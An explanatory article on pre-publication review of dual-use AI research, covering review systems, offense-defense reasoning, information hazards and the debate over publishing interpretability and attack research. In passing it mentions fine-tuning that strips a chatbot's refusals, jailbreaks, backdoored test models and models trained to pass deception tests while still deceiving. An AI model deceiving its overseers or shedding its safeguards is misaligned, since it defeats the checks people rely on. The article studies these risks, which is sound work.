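# Pre-publication review of dual-use AI research: how it works and whom it binds

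## What pre-publication review of AI research is

Pre-publication review is a check of a paper, dataset, code release or article by someone other than its authors before it becomes public. In artificial intelligence (AI) research, the reviewer may be a colleague, a company lawyer, a conference's ethics adviser or a government official. The reviewer may check whether the work is dangerous, reveals trade secrets or could cause embarrassment. In ordinary peer review, by contrast, other scientists judge whether a result is correct and worth publishing. A result can fail pre-publication review even if it is correct and important, and sometimes because it is.

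Some writers use the term more narrowly. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, defined it as "a strong norm or policy" of holding informed and serious discussions about the ethics of publishing. That definition leaves out concerns about trade secrets and embarrassment, which also stop papers from being published.

The concern about danger rests on the idea of dual-use research, which is research whose results can be used for both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) classified all of AI as dual-use, because people can use both AI systems and the knowledge of how to design them for good or bad purposes. That category is too broad for reviewers to use in deciding which papers to stop.

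In biology, a US government policy of May 2024 defined a narrower category, "dual use research of concern", as life-sciences research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or products that someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. Executive Order 14292 rescinded the policy in May 2025 and set a 120-day review to replace it, according to the National Academies. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) called for a similar category in AI. This is difficult because much AI research develops very general capabilities, as *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) pointed out. A better training method, for example, may help a little with nearly every harmful use without being specific to any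 of them.

### What there is to review

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper from a coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, uses "publication" to cover peer-reviewed papers, preprints (papers posted online before peer review), blog posts and open-source code. Model weights, datasets, evaluation results and opinion articles also belong on the list. Weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model.

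These items differ in what they give outsiders. A paper describes a method that the reader must still implement. Code saves some of that work, and model weights save nearly all of it. A dataset may supply the only thing another group lacked, and evaluation results (scores and transcripts from tests of a model) may show where the model's safeguards fail. An opinion article usually reveals no technique, but an employer may still want to review it before publication.

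Authors can also choose how much of a piece of work to share. Brundage and colleagues described a spectrum from a rough idea, through pseudocode, to a trained model with source code and tutorials. The less authors share, the more skill and computing power another group needs to recreate the capability, which slows both criminals and honest researchers. In 2018, many groups already published source code without the hyperparameters, the training settings that make it work. Whittlestone and Ovadya separate a release into content, timing and distribution, which gives a reviewer more options than approving or rejecting publication.

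The publication route limits what a reviewer can prevent. A speaker at a National Academies workshop compared two routes for AI models in biology. On the journal route, publishers screen a manuscript and peers review it before it appears, and authors typically release the model only with the final paper. On the preprint route, the manuscript goes online straight after screening, and the fuller review comes later. Rejecting a paper that is already online does not keep its contents from the public.

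In pre-publication review, someone reads a piece of work and decides whether the public may see it. This differs from vetting a model before release, in which testers run the system to help someone decide whether customers may use it. The two coincide when a developer publishes a model's weights, since doing so releases the model.

Elsewhere, a government can examine a model closely while the public learns nothing of the result, as recent practice in the United States shows. The White House has a framework for reviewing the most advanced models, but as of September 2026 it had not published it, and the companies that had read it were the big ones, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). That same month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them,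 according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, which cited Politico. Meanwhile, the small US government centre that assesses new models had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

### The 2018 report on malicious use

AI researchers took the idea of pre-publication review from older fields. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018, had 26 authors from universities, think tanks, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, OpenAI and elsewhere. It followed a workshop on the same subject in Oxford a year earlier. Brundage and colleagues listed "pre-publication risk assessment in technical areas of special concern" among their priorities for further research. They meant analysing the risks a particular capability would pose if it became widely available, and using that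 analysis to decide whether to publish it and how fully. They suggested digital security and adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs and training data that make models fail, as candidate areas for this assessment.

Pre-publication review of AI research is modelled on computer security, where researchers commonly warn the affected company about a flaw before publishing it, and often publish a proof of concept instead of a working attack. One AI example from the 2018 paper is software that imitates a chosen person's voice. Full publication might be too risky because criminals could use the software for automated fraud and disinformation, but security researchers could also use it to test defences.

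They put the proposal as a question. They also asked whether such measures would be premature, whether anyone can say in advance, with high confidence, which capabilities are prone to abuse, and how a research community would adopt the practice without regulation. They expected the harm to a field to depend on how often papers were restricted. Restricting a handful, as in biotechnology, might do little harm. If restriction became common, the field would need institutions to balance the interests of everyone affected. They imagined bodies that would hold a paper back until safeguards existed, while its writers kept their claim to priority and their credit.

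The caution made sense in a field where openness was the default. Researchers put a large share of new work online, from rough outlines to full source code, which let others build on it and quickly turn theory into applications. They also defended this openness. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite the backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that planned to charge for access, and the growing number of conferences that required code and data from authors. When researchers did withhold results in 2018, it was usually to protect intellectual property, for instance to keep a rival group from making a later discovery first.

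A year later, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of malicious use, and prominent researchers sharply criticised the decision. The default of open publication has since weakened. By January 2026, companies were withholding research they might otherwise have shared, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*.

### The five parts of a review system

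Any review system can be described by who must submit work, what triggers a review, who decides, what criteria they use, and what happens after a refusal.

The duty to submit can come from an employment contract, a grant, a law or the rules of a conference. Outside evaluators, which are independent organisations that test a developer's models or practices, may also have to show their reports to that developer. A blogger with no such ties does not have to submit work for review.

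The trigger for review may be a topic, as in the 2018 proposal, or any release at all. Google said in 2019 that it did not make research available "without first reviewing the potential risks for abuse", which Whittlestone and Ovadya singled out as one of the most notable public positions of the time. Some critics think that publication is the wrong moment for review. The virologist Michael Imperiale told a National Academies workshop that "the publication stage is way too late in the process". *Thorny Roses* (2023), a study of dual use in language technology, describes an alternative in which an Ethics and Society Review board examines research when scientists submit the proposal. Early review can steer a project before anyone has invested in it, but reviewers have to judge results that do not exist yet.

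Reviewers need to understand the hazard and have some independence from the outcome, but they seldom have both. Imperiale said that most people who do this kind of review for journals do not really know what the concerns are. A company's reviewers may understand the hazard far better, but they work for an organisation with money at stake.

Review criteria range from general factors to numerical scores. Google listed the scale of benefit against harm, the nature and uniqueness of the work, and the options for mitigation. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute suggested that peer reviewers combine risk scores into a "total risk average". If the average exceeded a set threshold, a journal could reject the paper, send it to a third-party group of experts or publish it under stricter requirements. A threshold lets authors see what level of risk would trigger these measures, though the scores themselves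 are still guesses.

After a refusal, an author may revise the paper, appeal, wait or submit it elsewhere. Imperiale described researchers who try one journal after another until one agrees to publish. An employee whose company refuses cannot get around the refusal this way, because her contract applies whichever journal she chooses.

### Advisory review, mandatory review and publication norms

In advisory review, the author receives a verdict but can ignore it. Mandatory review is required by a contract, funder or law, and the author must follow the verdict; the lifelong review of former US intelligence officers is an extreme case. A publication norm is a shared expectation among researchers about what to publish, when and in how much detail. It has no legal force, researchers don't have to submit anything, and an author who breaks it risks only the disapproval of colleagues. Partnership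 on AI tried to create such a norm by urging authors to discuss the possible consequences of their work even where no conference required it.

Review is mandatory rather than advisory when a contract gives a company the right to approve an evaluator's report, not just comment on it, because the evaluator then can't publish without the company's consent. Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated with outside evaluators in October 2026 over what those evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their conclusions and what they published, but that for new firms it reserved the right both to comment and to approve. OpenAI said that it didn't seek approval over the full text but redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major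 redactions. That amounts to mandatory review of the confidential passages alone, and how much it restricts evaluators depends on who decides which passages are confidential.

### Danger, competition and reputation

Suppose a researcher at an AI company discovers that a few hundred extra training examples will make a chatbot stop refusing to help with cyberattacks. Her paper gives the recipe, explains the safety training it undoes, and includes a table showing that her employer's model starts complying faster than a rival's. The company's reviewer replies in one line that the paper is not approved for release.

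Any one of three concerns would be enough to explain the refusal. The recipe is dangerous because anyone could follow it. The account of the safety training shows rivals how the company builds its product. The table makes that product look worse than a competitor's, which could hurt the company's reputation.

The reply fits all of these, so the researcher would learn more by asking what change would get the paper approved. A reviewer worried about danger would want the recipe removed, or publication delayed until developers had a fix, and could leave the table in. A reviewer protecting trade secrets would cut the description of the training, including passages of no use to an attacker. A reviewer protecting the company's image would cut the table and might leave the recipe in.

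Real cases show the same mixture of motives. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers, and Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) gives competition as the motive. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, former researchers also said that the company had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, which looks more like concern for reputation. They said it had also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which an outsider could attribute to more than one motive. All of these claims come from what former staff told a newspaper.

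In 2018, Brundage and colleagues warned against citing misuse as an excuse when the real motive is corporate competitiveness. They asked anyone who adopted new restrictions to state the reasons publicly so that others could evaluate them. But fully explaining why a paper is dangerous can reveal some of the information the restrictions are meant to withhold.

### Confidentiality and non-disparagement

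Employers can protect their secrets and their reputation with separate contract terms. A confidentiality agreement forbids disclosing the employer's non-public information, while a non-disparagement clause forbids criticizing the employer, even if the criticism reveals no secret. The *Speak Out Act* (2022), a US law on sexual harassment and assault disputes, makes the same distinction. It defines a nondisclosure clause as one that requires a party not to disclose or discuss certain conduct or information, and a nondisparagement clause as one that requires a party not to make a negative statement about another party.

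A person can break a confidentiality clause without breaking a non-disparagement clause, and vice versa. A former employee who publicly praises an unreleased model discloses a secret without disparaging anyone. If she instead writes an article arguing from the company's press releases that it spends too little on safety, she discloses no secrets, but a non-disparagement clause could still forbid it.

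The two are harder to separate in a live dispute. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reported that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 and said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company denied that the dismissals had anything to do with speaking out. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, said OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interest, and their joint letter said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders cannot judge between these accounts without knowing what the information was, and if OpenAI is right, the researchers may not disclose it.

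## How a reviewer weighs publishing against withholding

A reviewer who decides that a paper is dangerous still has to work out whether withholding it would make anyone safer. The people who might misuse the result may already know it, and the people who could protect others may need the paper to do so. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) compared step by step how publication helps each group. They took the idea from international relations, where scholars ask whether a weapon such as the machine gun favours attack or defence, and applied it to scientific knowledge.

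Their analysis covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out unemployment, military instability and every benefit of open science apart from security, so a paper that makes misuse somewhat more likely could still be worth publishing for other reasons.

### What attackers and defenders gain from a paper

An attacker gains nothing from a paper if they would have had the same knowledge without it. They might discover it themselves or get it from another attacker, and the more likely this is, the less a reviewer achieves by withholding the paper. Authors often also argue that a rival group will soon publish the same thing, or that their paper adds only a little to what is already in print. Shevlane and Dafoe reject both arguments because every group would publish if every group reasoned that way. They want researchers to ask which decision the whole field should adopt.

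The attacker also has to be able to use the paper. Some papers contain everything an attack requires, while others are useless without a lot of money and expertise. Even a purely defensive paper may help an attacker, since a description of a detector can show how to avoid it.

Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply a result but could not have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone", and its position depends on what the authors release. A new scientific insight matters most to experts who had not quite reached it. Model weights matter most to people who cannot afford to train a model. Code matters most to less skilled attackers, because experts can rebuild it from the paper, so a reviewer who has the authors remove it will hinder those attackers but hardly slow the experts.

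Defenders, too, may already know what the paper would tell them. If a technology has one obvious misuse, a warning about it adds nothing, but if a system has many hidden weaknesses, news of one is valuable. Even then, publication protects people only if someone works on a solution, one exists, and it reaches those at risk. Some weaknesses are too deep in a system for a superficial change to remove, and some attacks overwhelm any defence. A fix also spreads slowly if millions of people must each adopt it, unlike a fix to a website's code, which the owner can make for every visitor at once.

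### Why software security is a poor guide to AI

Computer security researchers usually warn a product's maker about a flaw before publishing it, and the same analysis explains why this often works. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, since finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

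Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand in buildings around the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Research on how to make a virus may help others develop a vaccine, but some viruses, including HIV, still have none. Publishing uranium-enrichment research in the 1960s would have helped countries build nuclear bombs without helping anyone survive them, because knowing how to design a centrifuge doesn't help an engineer build a better bunker.

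Both sides of the argument over GPT-2 borrowed from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from that field. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and released their version to show that partial publication was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, while OpenAI waited several months.

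Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the comparison with software flaws holds, because AI misuse often exploits a social habit instead of a programming error. In one case, criminals used generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, relying on the assumption that a familiar voice belongs to the person it sounds like. Programmers can't patch that assumption, and people would lose something useful if they gave it up. Warning the public about machine-written text has a similar drawback, since readers may start to distrust true reports as well.

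Automatic detection is a limited defense because attackers can train their systems to evade a detector. A team at the University of Washington saw signs of this with Grover, a language model they built to write fake news so that others could study the threat. After their detector filtered Grover's articles, those that got through were harder to detect unless the team retrained the detector on many of them. Detecting fake voices on phone calls would be harder still, because someone might have to monitor the calls and would sometimes flag innocent ones.

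The defenders may also need publication less than the attackers do. They are often large technology companies such as Facebook, which employs many AI researchers who could probably discover the relevant insight on their own. A government that runs disinformation campaigns might discover it too, but many weaker attackers could not. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing computer security research does.

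This conclusion comes from comparing how the fields work, without measuring misuse, and it applies unevenly within AI. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, much as a website's owner can change the site. But once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't change those copies. A reviewer looking at a paper about a newly found weakness should therefore ask who holds the weights.

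### Beliefs about risk and openness

Two careful reviewers can follow the same steps and still disagree. Whittlestone and Ovadya trace most such disputes to different beliefs about the world, and only some to different values. One reviewer may mainly fear misuse, while another fears that withholding will leave control of AI to a few wealthy research groups and countries. They may also disagree about whether withholding works at all and how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. Someone who expects such systems soon has a reason to set up a review process now, even if today's papers don't need one.

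To estimate whether people will misuse a capability, Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest looking at how aware malicious people are of it, what skills and resources they would need, and whether the return is high enough for them to keep using it. AI researchers may not know these things, so the two recommend bringing in specialists, such as disinformation experts for work on synthetic media.

The field as a whole, rather than a single reviewer, has to settle which kinds of release are available, when to use each, who decides and by what process, and who manages and pays for the system. Whittlestone and Ovadya think an established process would also address the fear of concentrated power, because a company would find it harder to cite the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping its advances to itself.

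### Information hazards

Researchers who worry about publishing a result often call it an "infohazard". Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard in *Information Hazards* as a risk arising from the actual or potential spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He set aside false information, which can also do harm.

He divided these hazards partly by the form the information takes, which affects what a reviewer can usefully remove. In a data hazard, the danger lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, so authors can cut them and publish the rest. In an idea hazard, the general idea is enough for a capable reader to work out the details. Sometimes it is enough to learn that something is possible, as with the first nuclear bomb. Cutting the methods section then achieves little, because the abstract already reveals the dangerous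 information.

An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to information that is already public. An attacker has to find an effective method among many possible ways of doing harm, so a paper that ranks a society's worst vulnerabilities saves him the search. This weakens the common defence that a risky paper contains only facts already in print.

Reviewers can create an attention hazard themselves. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Quietly requesting changes before anyone outside has heard of a paper carries less of this risk than publicly announcing that it is too dangerous to release.

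Bostrom's definition of an information hazard does not specify whose harm counts. He notes that, for a criminal, the possibility that the police will learn his location is a hazard. His list of types also includes embarrassment and the loss of a firm's intellectual property to a rival. All three concerns that might lead an employer to refuse a paper (danger, competition and reputation) can therefore count as information hazards. Calling something an information hazard doesn't justify withholding a paper until someone has said who would suffer and how much. Bostrom catalogued the harms but left that assessment to others, and he did not weigh the harms against the benefits of information.

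### A worked example

A simple formula shows how the weighing might go. Suppose a reviewer can withhold a paper for *T* months. Let *m* be the harm that publication would enable each month, *d* the harm that defenders would avert each month if they had the paper, *s* the scientific value lost each month, and *r* the one-off cost of the review. The net benefit of withholding is then

*T*(*m* − *d* − *s*) − *r*

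This example uses arbitrary units, with *m* = 10, *d* = 4, *s* = 3 and *r* = 6. Each month of withholding prevents 10 units of harm but loses 7 units of benefit, for a net gain of 3. Six months bring a gain of 18, or 12 after subtracting 6 for the review. One month brings a gain of 3, or −3 after the same subtraction. The break-even point is *r* divided by the monthly gain, or two months, so a shorter delay is worse here than publishing at once, even though it may look like a safe compromise.

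If defenders could do more with the paper, so that *d* = 8, each month of withholding would lose 1 unit, and publishing would be better at any *T*.

Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis covers the first two terms. The value of *m* includes only harm that attackers could not do without the paper, so it can change during the delay. Suppose attackers would find the result themselves after three months. From then on, withholding prevents no harm, while defenders and scientists still go without the paper. Withholding gains 9 units in the first three months and loses 21 in the next three. Subtracting another 6 for the review gives a total of −18 after six months. The reviewer therefore needs to estimate how long others would take to reproduce the result, as well as how dangerous it is.

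The reviewer can also reduce what defenders lose from a delay. If the authors privately send the paper to everyone who could build a defence, defenders lose nothing, and the monthly gain from waiting rises to 7 units. A six-month delay is then worth 36 units instead of 12. The same reasoning supports warning a software maker before publishing a flaw in its product.

| Illustrative case | Gain per month | Net benefit after 1 month | Net benefit after 6 months |
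|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 3 | −3 | 12 |
| Defenders could do more with the paper (*d* = 8) | −1 | −7 | −12 |
| Attackers find the result after 3 months | 3, then −7 | −3 | −18 |
| Authors warn all defenders privately | 7 | 1 | 36 |

### What the formula leaves out

No reviewer knows *m*, and an average can hide how widely its possible values differ. Suppose there is a 90% chance that *m* is 2 and a 10% chance that it is 82. The average is still 10, so withholding for six months still has an average net benefit of 12 units. But that average combines a 90% chance of a net loss of 36 units with a 10% chance of a net gain of 444. A company that reviewed its past decisions would find that most of its refusals had done more harm than good, even though the policy was right.

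Uncertainty also favours waiting if the reviewer can learn something in the meantime, because, unlike withholding, publication cannot be undone. If she could discover the true value of *m* after one month, she could then release the harmless papers and hold the dangerous ones for the full six months, which would raise the average benefit from 12 to 34.5. However, she may learn little while the paper stays secret, since nobody outside is using the result. She would have to test it or consult people who know how attackers work.

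The formula fits rare catastrophes even less well, because it assumes that harm accrues steadily and that each month of delay prevents some of it. If publication would cause a single disaster, a six-month delay only postpones it, unless someone uses the time to build a defence. A good record with minor papers is also weak evidence that a major one will be harmless. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a forum post by Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), pointed out that a few publication decisions will account for most of the impact.

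Some results are dangerous only in combination. Suppose two papers are harmless separately but together enable 10 units of harm a month. Two reviewers at different companies each assess one paper, estimate *m* at zero, and approve it. If the first paper is already public, publishing the second adds all 10 units, even though its authors may have done nothing unusual. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that decision-makers may need to assess a whole strand of research instead of one paper at a time, but a company's reviewer can't see what reviewers at other companies are about to approve.

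The formula also adds everyone's gains and losses together. A company that withholds a paper can usually keep using the result, so the public loses *s* while the company keeps an advantage over its rivals.

### The case for and against publishing interpretability research

In research on voice imitation, the harmful uses are easy to tell from the beneficial ones. With safety research, the worry may be that the work makes AI systems more capable. People disagree most about mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a model to explain why it behaves as it does. Researchers hope it will let them detect problems such as deception, which tests of a model's answers can miss. But understanding how a model works may also help someone build a stronger one.

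Hobbhahn and Chan asked whether findings of this kind could advance capabilities faster than alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. They thought the answer varied from paper to paper. They recommended that authors first show work with high capability potential to a small number of trusted people and organisations, and publish the rest widely. They worried most about fundamental insights into how networks work, because these could lead to new designs. They saw less risk in methods that only detect something inside a model, and very little in further examples of known findings.

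One post's case for publishing is that if alignment is hard, many people need to build on each other's work, and newcomers can't read documents that circulate only among friends. Publication also exposes mistakes to criticism. But most people in machine learning care more about capabilities than alignment, so a widely read paper may mainly help capabilities. One commenter on the post preferred invitation-only workshops as a way to bring in new researchers.

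Another writer, quoted by a commenter, thought interpretability depended more on good software tools than on a few great insights. Workshops might be enough if it depended on insights, but he thought tools improve only when thousands of people use them, complain about them and change them. He would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could look inside their own models by then. An opponent of wide publication answered that people may understand the components of a powerful system without understanding the system they build from them.

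Both sides also appeal to the relative size of the two fields. Few people work on interpretability and very many work on capabilities, so supporters of openness expect a published finding to speed up the smaller field more. Opponents expect the larger field to use the finding first, because its problems are easier. A commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study*, another forum post, challenged that inference. The commenter argued that one more way to improve capabilities is worth little if there are many, while a single workable way to improve alignment is worth a great deal if there are hardly any. This was a point of logic, and the commenter had no data on how many ways there are to improve either.

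The most far-reaching argument for secrecy is that knowledge that helps align AI can't be separated from knowledge that improves it. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post said that it was "all one tech tree", comparing neural networks to quantum mechanics, which does not divide into one branch for reactors and another for bombs. He thought that understanding a network helps people align it and improve it about equally, and that nobody could tell in advance which findings were exceptions. He accepted that, by this reasoning, current interpretability work is fairly safe to publish because it explains so little, but added that it also does little for alignment.

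His argument therefore supports publishing now and closing the field later, if it begins to succeed. That moment is hard to notice before it has passed. Lucius, one of the people whose opinions Hobbhahn and Chan collected, wanted the field to prepare early by developing norms of secrecy and ways for organisations to share results under some level of trust.

Nate Soares, another contributor, went further and said that if he had "magic coordination powers", he would create a large interpretability community whose members shared research freely with each other, kept it from the rest of the world and promised not to use it to advance capabilities. The weak point is the coordination this would require. When someone asked how sharing within a trusted group could work across several organisations, the person who had proposed it could suggest little beyond keeping results within one research group.

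Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that secrecy would stunt a field that needs to grow. He agreed that authors should ask whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities, but thought that trying to trace every indirect effect would paralyse researchers. He also thought the choice of project mattered more than the decision to publish, because a researcher whose result is harmful to publish should probably have worked on something else.

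Hobbhahn and Chan's compromise fits these arguments better than a general ban does. A reviewer can act on a specific suspicion, such as that a finding points to a cheaper way to train models. But a vague fear that understanding is dangerous applies to almost every paper in the field, so acting on it would keep the field from growing.

### Evidence of spillover

The example both sides discuss most dates from 2022. Researchers at Anthropic had studied induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Other researchers then designed an architecture called H3 and said this work had inspired it. H3 has an advantage on long texts because its computation grows with *n* log *n*, where *n* is the text's length, while a standard model's grows with *n*². For a text of about 1,000 words, that is very roughly ten thousand steps against a million, ignoring constant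 factors. The designers of Hyena, a later architecture that built on H3, also credited the study of induction heads.

H3 shows that capability researchers read and use interpretability papers, but not that they gained much from them. One reply to *Interpretability externalities case study* said that authors had credited interpretability with earlier advances, but that none had contributed to state-of-the-art models as far as the writer knew. Designs that look promising in small models often stop helping as models grow. The same writer cautioned that because so few advances of any kind last, a single one from interpretability could matter a great deal.

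Estimates of spillover also depend on what people count as interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, judged that the field's effect on capabilities had historically been small, but listed recent exceptions. These included scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training data, but many people would not call that work interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the study of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another, with "numerous fundamental improvements". But it counts informal analysis that engineers do while trying to improve a model, which a reviewer can hardly restrict without restricting machine learning in general.

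More recent evidence is indirect. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks, compared models' scores on capability and safety tests. Among models from the same organisation, capability had an average correlation of −0.14 with misalignment and +0.26 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Models with similar capability scores from different organisations differed in safety. Developers can evidently change one property without changing the other in step, which counts against the strongest form of the "one tech tree" argument. But the scores describe finished models, so they can't show the effects of publishing a finding.

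Publishing some techniques should help safety more than capabilities. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested adding synthetic documents to a model's training data to improve its behaviour, and reported only a marginal effect on general capabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes a way to erase a dangerous concept from a model. The method reduced accuracy on that subject to near chance while leaving general abilities intact.

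But the benefits to safety are also uncertain. Barez and colleagues report that AI agents investigating other models do not clearly perform better with current mechanistic tools. They add that techniques for editing what a model knows could let an attacker plant false information in it, and that more precise techniques make such attacks harder to notice. In response, they stress access control and auditing for deployed models, which restrict who can alter a model and leave researchers free to publish. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still listed how to communicate results with the least risk of misuse as an unsolved question.

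### Attack methods and deliberately flawed models

According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), the share of safety papers that tried to understand models (interpretability) fell from 55.9% in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Over the same period, the share on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. A reviewer of safety papers is now more likely to see one that describes how to defeat a safeguard.

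Attack research is closer than interpretability to the cases that Shevlane and Dafoe had in mind. Developers need to know which attacks work, and a published attack lets others test whether a repair holds. An attacker can use the same description, often with less effort, because he needs only one working attack while the developer has to stop them all. The developer may also learn less than it seems because, as Barez and colleagues point out, finding a prompt that defeats a safeguard doesn't explain why the safeguard failed or how to improve it. A paper that explains the cause is much more useful to defenders, so a reviewer can ask authors who understand it to add the explanation as well as remove the attack instructions.

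Authors already make some of these judgements. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), an interpretability paper, warns that its methods could help someone target a model's weaknesses. Its authors therefore reported aggregate results on simple tasks and a small model, and did not release harmful prompts. Readers lose little from this when the claim is about the average, but if the claim were that a particular safeguard fails, others could not check it without the prompts.

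*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses a different defence. Its authors concede that someone might use interpretability findings to disable the safety mechanisms of a model whose weights are public, but say that simpler attacks already do this. Shevlane and Dafoe would be wary of this argument, because it resembles the claim that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature. The argument is stronger here than usual, though, because an attacker has no reason to choose a harder attack, however many papers describe it, when an easier one is available to everyone. That would change if developers found a way to block the easier attack.

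Deliberately flawed models raise a similar problem. Researchers may train a model to have a hidden fault, such as a backdoor that changes its behaviour when a certain phrase appears, to test whether auditors can find it. Other groups need the model to repeat the test. If it is small and weak, its weights are of little use to an attacker, but the training recipe may work just as well on a model that people rely on. A reviewer could therefore approve releasing the weights but not the recipe, which reverses the usual practice. Grover was a harder case because the model could itself do the harm it was meant to illustrate. Its makers published the code, at first gave the larger model's weights only to researchers who emailed them, and released the weights openly several months later.

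Publication can also make a test less useful. Hobbhahn and Chan worried that developers would train against published tools and benchmarks for detecting deception, and end up with models that pass those tests but deceive in ways nobody has thought of. They suggested keeping some evaluations in reserve. Similarly, once everyone knows what fault was planted in a model, an auditor who finds it has proved very little. Giving auditors the model but keeping the description of the fault secret preserves the test until one of them publishes what the fault is.

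## Voluntary review and publication norms in AI research

A university researcher's decision to publish a risky result usually gets no such review, because no law or contract requires it. AI researchers have tried several substitutes: published recommendations, ethics review at conferences, a grant programme that withholds money until a panel has discussed the risks, and secrecy rules that two safety organisations imposed on themselves. These are voluntary because nobody has to submit to a particular conference or apply for a particular grant. But anyone who does must accept the conditions, so some of these systems have more force than a norm.

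### The Partnership on AI's six recommendations

In 2021, Partnership on AI addressed two recommendations each to individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals.

It asked researchers to report more in their papers and to discuss harmful consequences as a normal part of their work. A paper should state what it contributes and why, what consequences it might have, and how much computing power it took, which helps a reviewer estimate who could afford to repeat the work. To avoid generic warnings, authors should concentrate on what their own result adds and cite others for the dangers of the field. A small improvement in face recognition might need only a sentence, while a breakthrough would need a proper discussion.

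Research leaders, such as managers and heads of university groups, should review a project's consequences early, while the project can still change, and should praise researchers who point out risks. At present, those researchers may lose funding, have a paper rejected or see a rival publish first during a long review.

Conferences and journals should divide the review of a paper's risks between two groups. Ordinary peer reviewers would judge how well the authors had discussed the consequences, much as they judge whether the authors know the earlier literature. A separate panel from several disciplines would decide whether the risks justified cutting, delaying or withholding the paper. If the same people did both, an honest account of the dangers could keep a paper from being published, and authors would learn to play them down. The panel should not rely on the authors' own account either,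 since that would give authors the same incentive.

Partnership on AI also suggested, but left for further work, an advisory body for AI modelled on the US board that advises on risky biology. It did the same with a set of risk levels like laboratory biosafety levels, with extra scrutiny for research that makes an activity vastly easier to scale, lets machines impersonate people or departs radically from common designs. Risk levels would give reviewers narrower categories than "dual-use", but someone would still have to assign each paper a level.

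### The first NeurIPS ethics reviews

The most prominent test of these ideas began before the recommendations appeared, when the organisers of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) required every 2020 submission to include a statement of its potential broader impact, covering both good and bad outcomes. NeurIPS is one of the main venues for machine-learning research, and publishing there helps researchers get jobs and funding. Under the call for papers, quoted in Ofer's forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to*, the conference could also reject a paper on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality.

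Technical reviewers checked whether the authors had addressed broader impact adequately, and could flag a paper for ethical concerns. The programme chairs, who run the selection, sent a flagged paper to a pool of ethics advisers only if its technical reviews were strong. They referred 13 papers. The conference rejected four of these on ethical grounds, about one in 2,400 of its 9,467 submissions, and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact statement or remove a problematic dataset.

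A thematic analysis of hundreds of the 2020 statements found that they varied in how specific they were, how certain they sounded and whether they focused on benefits or harms. Authors wrote about bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and some recommended ways to reduce future harm. Because authors want their papers accepted, what they are willing to say in these statements is weak evidence of what dangers they think their work poses.

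In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed researchers about the requirement to write broader impact statements, including how they had drafted theirs and what they thought afterwards. Partnership on AI cited the paper when describing researchers who felt responsible for the effects of their research but did not know what to do about them. Other researchers told the organisation that such effects were none of their business and that they should pursue only scientific progress.

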